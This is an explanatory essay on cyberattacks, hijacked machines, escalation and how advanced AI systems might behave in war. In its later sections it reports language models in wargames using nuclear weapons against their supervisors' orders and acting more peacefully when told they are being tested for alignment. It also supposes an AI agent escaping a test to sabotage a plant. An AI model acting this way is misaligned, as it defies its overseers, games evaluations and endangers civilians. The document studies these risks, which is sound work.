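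Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 43% expected from random choice. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% chose to escalate, compared with 29% expected from random choice. The difference between the two kinds of attack is real, but much smaller than in the headline figures.

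The cadets were also about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack. The attacker's identity made a bigger difference. If Iran's army was responsible, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran, but only 7% did if the attackers were insurgents with known Iranian ties. A deniable attack starts at a low level of severity, so a victim can respond somewhat more severely and still stay well short of war.

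That reconciles some of the earlier findings, but it is only partly reassuring. A third of the cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, so the firebreak between cyber and physical conflict did not restrain a large minority. Only 12% answered an armed attack with a cyber operation, so few used hacking as a way to avoid further escalation. The cadets were considering a small attack in Somalia, and cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians. They might be more cautious with a nuclear power, or much less cautious if the attack killed commuters in Chicago.

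### Calm and crisis

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that hacking can ease or worsen tensions, depending on the situation. In calm periods, it gives leaders nonlethal options that seem less threatening than weapons. In an acute crisis, the same tools create more chances for provocation, mistakes and misreading, and each side's reactions can intensify the other's. Michael Fischerkeller similarly thinks, in a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, that the evidence of restraint holds for everyday competition, in which operations rarely do as much harm as an armed attack. He thinks applying that evidence to crises and wars risks unintended escalation.

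This view fits the evidence better than a general claim that hacking is either safe or dangerous, but it is hard to test because almost all the data come from calm periods. Analysts have to judge each route from a hack to a wider conflict separately, partly by using wargames.

### Blaming the wrong country

The evidence suggests that doubt about who carried out an attack usually slows the response, although a government might still retaliate against the wrong country. In wargames described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. In a survey of 2,025 people described by Georgia Tech, support for retaliation fell as the government became less certain who was responsible. NATO's restrained response to the diverted Ukrainian drones fits this pattern.

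In one of those wargames, however, some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating because the attack was so severe, even though its source was disputed. One private security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed independent hackers, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Hijacked machines could produce the same combination of many deaths and little proof of who was responsible.

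People also guess who is responsible when evidence is missing. In the cadet experiment, 245 participants read about insurgents with no named sponsor, and 58% guessed that a state was behind them. Iran was the most common guess, followed by China and Russia. Only 8% of the group chose to retaliate against the state they suspected, so most did not act on their suspicions. That restraint may be harder after a massacre. Shandler and colleagues found that anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, linked an attack to demands for retaliation. They cite earlier research in which angry people supported punishing groups that merely resembled the attackers.

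### Striking before access is lost

Intruders can lose their access at any time. Borghard and Lonergan treat this as a limit on escalation, because a government may have nothing to retaliate with. But the risk of losing access could also push a government to use it early. They quote a 2017 statement to Congress in which American military and intelligence leaders warned that both sides in a crisis "would have an incentive to strike first."

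A simple model shows when that incentive is strong. Suppose a country has secret access to an enemy's power grid, and using it at the start of a war would reduce the cost of the war by a share V. Using it now makes war certain. Waiting leaves a chance of peace, but the enemy may find the intruder. If w is the chance that war will come anyway and s is the chance that the access survives until then, striking now is cheaper on average when

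V > (1 − w) / (1 − w·s)

Suppose the enemy has a 20% chance of finding an intruder in its systems on each day of a crisis. The intruder's access has a 21% chance of lasting a week (0.8^7). If war is 10% likely, striking now is worthwhile only if the access would prevent 92% of the losses from the war, which is implausible. If war is 90% likely, preventing 12% is enough. If the access were certain to last, striking first would never be worthwhile, however likely war seemed.

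The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Healey and Jervis's argument that the same weakness in hacking can be harmless in calm times and dangerous in a crisis. They also suggest that leaders who wrongly believe war is inevitable are a bigger danger than hackers whose access will expire.

No public case shows a state starting a war to use its access to an enemy's systems before that access expired. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, looked for this kind of haste in a 580-player wargame that combined cyber operations with nuclear weapons. Players' fears about their own side's weaknesses did not give them an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear forces became more willing to run an aggressive campaign against those forces.

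### More damage than planned

Attackers often cause more harm than they intended. WannaCry, a 2017 program that Borghard and Lonergan attribute to a North Korean group, did billions of dollars' worth of damage to hundreds of thousands of computers. A month later NotPetya, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies in many other countries and caused about $10 billion in damage by an American estimate. The victims' governments answered with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges, and so far such unplanned damage hasn't led to war.

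Neither program took control of moving machines, and deaths are much harder to avoid when the target is vehicles. Suppose a state wants to cause a traffic jam without killing anyone and orders 10,000 moving cars to stop. If one stop in 2,000 causes a fatal crash, the attack kills about five people on average, close to the seven killed in Shandler and colleagues' hypothetical train wreck, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than 1%. The other government would then face funerals and angry voters, even though the attackers meant to stay on the mild side of the firebreak.

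The attackers could explain that they had only wanted to cause a traffic jam, but that would mean admitting to the attack, and the victims might not believe them. *The cyber spiral?*, a Stanford dissertation, found that even in a wargame, players often misjudged their opponents' resolve, and that significant moves did little to change those judgments. But practitioners surveyed separately for the dissertation considered hacking decidedly less escalatory than physical attacks.

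### Removing approvals to save time

A government that fears losing its communications in the first minutes of an attack may let junior commanders act on their own authority, or let software act without human approval. In the 580-player wargame, weaknesses in a side's own nuclear command systems encouraged players to do both. Delegation and automation make it easier to respond after a surprise attack, but also easier to respond to a false alarm. The wargame is the best experimental evidence for this route to escalation, although its players had much less to fear from a mistake than a real president would.

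The danger of letting software respond to a cyberattack without human approval depends on the response. A taxi company can reasonably let software disconnect its fleet when it detects strange commands, because a false alarm only strands passengers. Automatically attacking the server that sent the commands is much riskier, because the attacker may have hijacked a hospital's computer in a third country. Requiring human approval would delay the counterattack by half an hour, but it would also give someone a chance to notice whose computer it was.

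### Caracas and Iran in 2026

The power went out in Caracas in January 2026 as American forces entered the city to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump attributed the outage to American expertise, but officials have said little about the method. Bahrami and colleagues count it as a well-timed cyber operation, though one success doesn't show that the attackers could repeat it.

Hacking supported force here but didn't replace it, since turning off the lights could not have captured Maduro. Bahrami and colleagues point out that the United States was far stronger than Venezuela, just as Russia was far stronger than Georgia when it combined hacking with an invasion in 2008. Russian hacking had limited effects at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a stronger opponent, and Ukraine recovered quickly.

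Gartzke's artillery comparison holds up, but good artillery can make an attack more tempting. Bahrami and colleagues note that cyber effects may have reduced casualties and changed what the operation was worth to the attacker. If leaders expect hacking to make a raid safer for their own soldiers, they may order raids that they would otherwise reject. Overconfident players created the same danger in the nuclear wargame. Proponents of the restraint view tend to miss it because they mostly consider whether a hack provokes the victim. Nobody outside the American government can say whether the expected safety of hacking led leaders to order the January raid.

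The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 followed a similar course at first. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said that cyber and space forces had acted first, disrupting Iranian communications and sensors. Bombs and missiles then caused the physical destruction.

Iran and its supporters then retaliated by hacking. In March, the group Handala claimed an attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, which confirmed a worldwide disruption of its computer systems. Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guards' hacking unit, claimed responsibility for a campaign against Israeli and American industrial equipment in March and April. In this war, force provoked hacking more clearly than the reverse. Iran also fired missiles and drones, so hacking added to its armed response without replacing it.

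The October attack on French freezers comes closest to hacking as a replacement for a military strike. If France is right about who did it, Iran damaged hundreds of businesses in a Western country without firing a missile, and France replied with diplomacy and sanctions. That supports the restraint view, but the support is much weaker because nobody died. The most important test of that view is whether a state would hold back after a hijacked machine had killed many of its people, and neither Caracas nor Iran provides one.

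### Rules and hotlines

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms for peacetime. One norm is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". Another is that a state should consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify who was responsible. On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine the same day. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

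The norms still give governments shared language for condemning an attack, but they set no consequences for states that ignore them. They also prohibit damage more clearly than access. A state that keeps hidden access to another country's power grid for years can say that it hasn't damaged anything, even though its access creates the pressure to strike early. A ban on such access would be very hard to verify, since the same intrusion could be for spying.

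Governments also disagree about how much to reveal about their red lines. Hurel and Mott recommend a balance between keeping an adversary guessing and making clear which cyber operations would cross those lines. The case for clarity seems stronger for hijacked vehicles and medical equipment. A government could announce that it will treat deaths from a hijacked machine like deaths from a missile.

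A direct line between governments could help them deal with mistakes. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2016 the Obama administration used such a channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but the two governments still disagreed about what Russia had done.

In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, and that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel would be most useful if an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and began opening valves at a plant in the other. The country that ran the test could identify the agent, name the servers it was using and promise to shut it down within minutes. The other country would have little reason to believe a bare denial, but engineers at the plant could check whether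 the commands stopped.

That would limit the damage and give both governments time to examine the records, but it would not prove the attack was an accident, because a deliberate attacker can also stop on request. The channel covers only two countries, so the disputes over the French freezers and the Polish energy sites would not have gone through it.

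## How might advanced AI systems at war use machines they can hack?

No AI system has yet fought a war for its own ends or chosen a state's weapons, so predictions about how a more advanced one would use hacked machines rest mostly on reasoning. Evidence supports some steps in that reasoning. AI models can already break into well-defended simulated networks, and known flaws have exposed whole fleets of machines to a single intruder. Researchers have also observed language models playing wargames, but there is no evidence about how a future system would weigh its options.

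An advanced AI system might fight for a government, or for its own goals if people had lost control of it. Much of the reasoning is the same in both cases, because either system needs electricity, factories and machines.

### Hacking, economic pressure or open force

An attacker can weaken a rival by hacking it secretly, cutting off its supplies or using open force. Hacking can hide who the attacker is, but it has usually done little damage. Cutting off supplies is slow and public, but it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Open force does the most damage and is the most likely to bring retaliation.

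Hackable machines blur these differences. The French freezer attack started fires without a missile, and an AI that hijacked a chemical plant could in theory cause as much damage as an airstrike while investigators still suspected an accident. The attack can be hidden only on a small scale, because a hundred plants burning on the same night would look deliberate. The attacker therefore has to give up either secrecy or most of the damage.

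Hijacking also adds to economic pressure, because an attacker can remotely shut down trucks and robots that its rival has already bought, whereas an ordinary embargo only stops new deliveries.

An attacker may be able to capture machines instead of destroying them. If a factory makes 1,000 robots a month, bombing it deprives the owner of those robots. Capturing it also gives them to the attacker, so the gap between the two sides changes by 2,000 a month. But the factory is still in the owner's country, where the owner can cut the power, stop deliveries of parts or send in soldiers. An attacker who controls the factory only through a network probably wouldn't keep it for long.

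A mobile fleet is easier to use quickly. Suppose an attacker can either control 10,000 delivery robots for six hours, until their maker shuts them down, or wreck them and keep them out of service for six months. Capture is better only if using the robots for six hours is worth more than denying them to their owner for six months. It might be, if the robots can block the roads to an airbase during a raid. The attacker could also use the robots first and then wreck them.

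Software is the easiest thing for an attacker to keep, because a thief who copies an AI model still has the copy after the owner repairs the network. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

A rival can disarm an AI that acts through robots by hijacking or disconnecting them, without attacking the data center where the AI runs. The AI could protect itself by giving each robot enough onboard software to work without a link, as some Ukrainian attack drones do near the target, but then it couldn't call the robots back.

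### A ladder of sabotage

The best-known plan for managing conflict between states over advanced AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it was finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

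The rivals' options form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centers.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

The third step can already be an attack on a cyber-physical system, because a data center's cooling runs on control loops like the one in the chemical tank. Hijacked machines would make it harder to tell which step of the ladder an attack is on. If hackers steered a delivery company's drone into a data center's transformers, the damage would fit the fourth step but the secrecy would fit the second, and the drone would belong to a company outside the conflict.

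Critics doubt that the threats would work. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack, and might do some of the work in hidden data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a clear enough line, and that most projections leave months or years to respond. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never specified exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

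MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes a different objection, that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers can go back to the last good version of a model, and even Stuxnet damaged only about a tenth of its possible targets. In the tabletop exercises its author had seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers to stop advanced AI development much earlier, by controlling chips and computing power.)

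Researchers at the think tank RAND pointed out that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it. If losing the project is the worst that can happen, the state is no worse off going ahead than stopping. The threat therefore has to include some further punishment, which MIRI considers much more dangerous than attacking the project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because the threat of sabotage makes that state spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest kinds of research.

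The objection about inspections is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could give a state some of this information at first, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. But a lab that expected sabotage would presumably improve it.

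Attribution is also a problem when sabotage is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project deters either way. They are right about deterrence, but they also want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the attack is anonymous and looks like a broken cooling pump, the rival won't know whom to negotiate with.

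Wildeford and Delaney also think that fear of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself, since an attack on an American data center might lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense and argue that the race for superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. That argument is a good one, but the critics are more convincing on whether the escalation ladder would control the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, still lists as an open question how countries could communicate their escalation ladders.

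### How secret access can rule out a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they might fail to find one.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth p − 0.1 to A and (1 − p) − 0.1 to B. Both prefer a settlement to war if

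p − 0.1 < x < p + 0.1

If both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 will do.

Now suppose A has secret access to B's robot factories and can stop them on the first day of the war. A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and demands at least 0.65. B doesn't know about the access, so it still puts A's chance at 0.5 and will concede at most 0.6, which is less than A will accept.

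| Situation | A accepts at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| A has secret access | 0.65 | 0.60 | None |
| B knows about the access and can't close it | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| A reveals the access and B closes it | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

A could prevent the war by telling B about its access, but B has no reason to believe this without proof, since A would say the same if it were bluffing. Proof would show B what to repair. Suppose the two sides split the difference whenever a deal is possible. A gets 0.75 if it proves its access and B can't close it, 0.5 if it proves its access and B can close it, and 0.65 if it fights. Revealing the access is better for A than war only if B's chance of closing it is below 40%. For many software flaws, B's chance would be far higher.

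Fearon's historical example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't expect Russia to believe it about this, and revealing its plan of attack could have ruined it.

The result for A and B assumes that each side acts as a single rational decision-maker that doesn't enjoy gambling, that they can divide the prize in any proportion, and that the winner of a war takes all of it. It also requires A's estimate to exceed B's by more than their combined losses from war. Here the gap between the estimates is 0.25 and the combined losses are 0.2.

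The weakest assumption is that B suspects nothing. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has the access, its estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. It will then concede 0.65, which is just enough for A. B might well be that suspicious if everyone expects hidden intruders. But it would then have to concede as much to an A that was bluffing, so it may prefer to search its networks first.

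AI could also make it easier to prove access. If A's AI keeps finding new flaws, a possibility Bahrami and colleagues raised, A can reveal one and keep the rest secret. B would then have to decide whether A had others.

Two sides can also fail to make peace even when neither has any secrets. Suppose each has access to the other's machines and both know it. A wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first, but only 0.35 if B does. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A needs a share of at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to give up its first strike, while B will give up its own only if A's share is at most 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. No share meets both conditions, so although many deals would be better than war for both sides, at least one side would always gain by breaking the deal and striking first. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes a war by itself. He thinks it more often makes other disputes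 harder to settle.

Fearon's account of preventive war is close to the reasoning behind MAIM. A state that is getting stronger can't commit itself to being moderate later, so a declining rival may attack now, even if it expects peace, because it fears the terms of that peace.

### Wargames played by language models

Fearon's model says what rational opponents would do. Wargames show what particular language models chose in particular games.

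Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of eight nations for 14 simulated days, with 27 actions to choose from. Each game began from one of three scenarios, including an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action without reliable warning. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the design with two simple, nontechnical interventions and reported much less escalation.

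Newer models are not consistently more cautious than older ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 models took catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes that violated their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't remove the risk.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

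That is discouraging for the bargaining model, because two sides can't reach a settlement they both prefer if neither ever concedes anything. But the scenarios described high stakes and the game rewarded gaining territory, so the AI models may have been playing to win a game.

Deadlines seemed to matter too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but when there was a deadline it escalated much further and won six of eight. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change.

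Payne's simulated accidents are the closest parallel to hijacking. The game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times, and in two of those wars an accident had turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. The owner of a hijacked missile battery would similarly have to explain an attack it hadn't ordered.

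The largest study used single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 8% to 23% of the time. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose a strike more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

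Payne's 95% is higher partly because each of his games gave the players many chances to launch a nuclear strike. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of the games would include one (1 − 0.981^31). The design of the games presumably explains much of the remaining gap.

When Jensen and colleagues asked the models the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

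Small changes in wording can have large effects on models' answers about war. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game with ten levels of pressure above doing nothing, and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 after adding one sentence saying the models were being tested for alignment with human values.

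Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A model may therefore look more peaceful in a safety test it recognizes as a test than it would be in use.

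These studies are good evidence against assuming that language models will be restrained in a crisis, but poor evidence of how often a future system would escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns against reading its results as predictions of real behavior, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with people in realistic simulations are scarce. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise doesn't claim that models mirror real decision-makers. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested, and a future system might have training, memory and goals that none of them had. None of the studies reports whether a model would choose to capture a factory rather than destroy it.

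### Reasons for restraint

Advanced AI might also make settlements easier. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could in principle examine A's secret access and tell B that it exists but not where. B would then raise its estimate to 0.75 and a deal would be possible. But B would also start searching for the flaw, probably with AI of its own, so A might still refuse the inspection.

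AI systems might be able to make more credible promises than governments, because one system could let another examine its software and confirm that it would keep an agreement. Nobody has shown that this works for a complex AI, and the owner could replace the software after the inspection. Credibility also doesn't guarantee peace. When Payne had Claude play against a copy of itself, each side generally believed the other's announcements, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. This was a single game, so it shows only that escalation is possible despite trust.

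The strongest reason for restraint may be that both sides need the same infrastructure. An AI that destroys power grids, chip factories and ports may be destroying things it depends on. In the bargaining example, if each side loses 0.15 from war instead of 0.1, a deal becomes possible again despite the secret access, because A then accepts 0.6 or more and B concedes up to 0.65.

Capture could have the opposite effect, because A's cost of war falls if it expects to take B's factories intact. Lowering that cost to 0.05 raises A's minimum demand to 0.7. Machines that are easy to hijack may therefore make war more attractive than machines that are only easy to destroy.

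### The people who depend on the machines

A fight over machines could harm people even if neither side wanted to. Suppose two AI systems are fighting for control of a driverless taxi fleet. One sends the cars toward a bridge, the other orders them to stop, and the owner shuts down the servers to keep both out. Each action might be reasonable on its own, but together they could strand passengers on a highway or cause a crash.

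Defending the machines can interrupt a service as much as attacking them. Suppose robots deliver medicine to 20,000 patients a day, and the operator disconnects every robot to stop a hijacking. If volunteers can cover 60% of the deliveries, 8,000 patients a day go without their medicine. Ukraine's power crews could switch to manual work after the 2015 cyberattack, but a city with no delivery drivers left would recover more slowly.

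Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. They also want states to avoid attacking data centers that only run consumer services. Remote sites would protect people from explosions, but not from losing services they need. If one data center trains a military model and also directs hospital robots, an attack meant to stop the training would also stop the robots. Hospitals could reduce that risk by running their robots from separate servers and regularly practicing deliveries without the robots.
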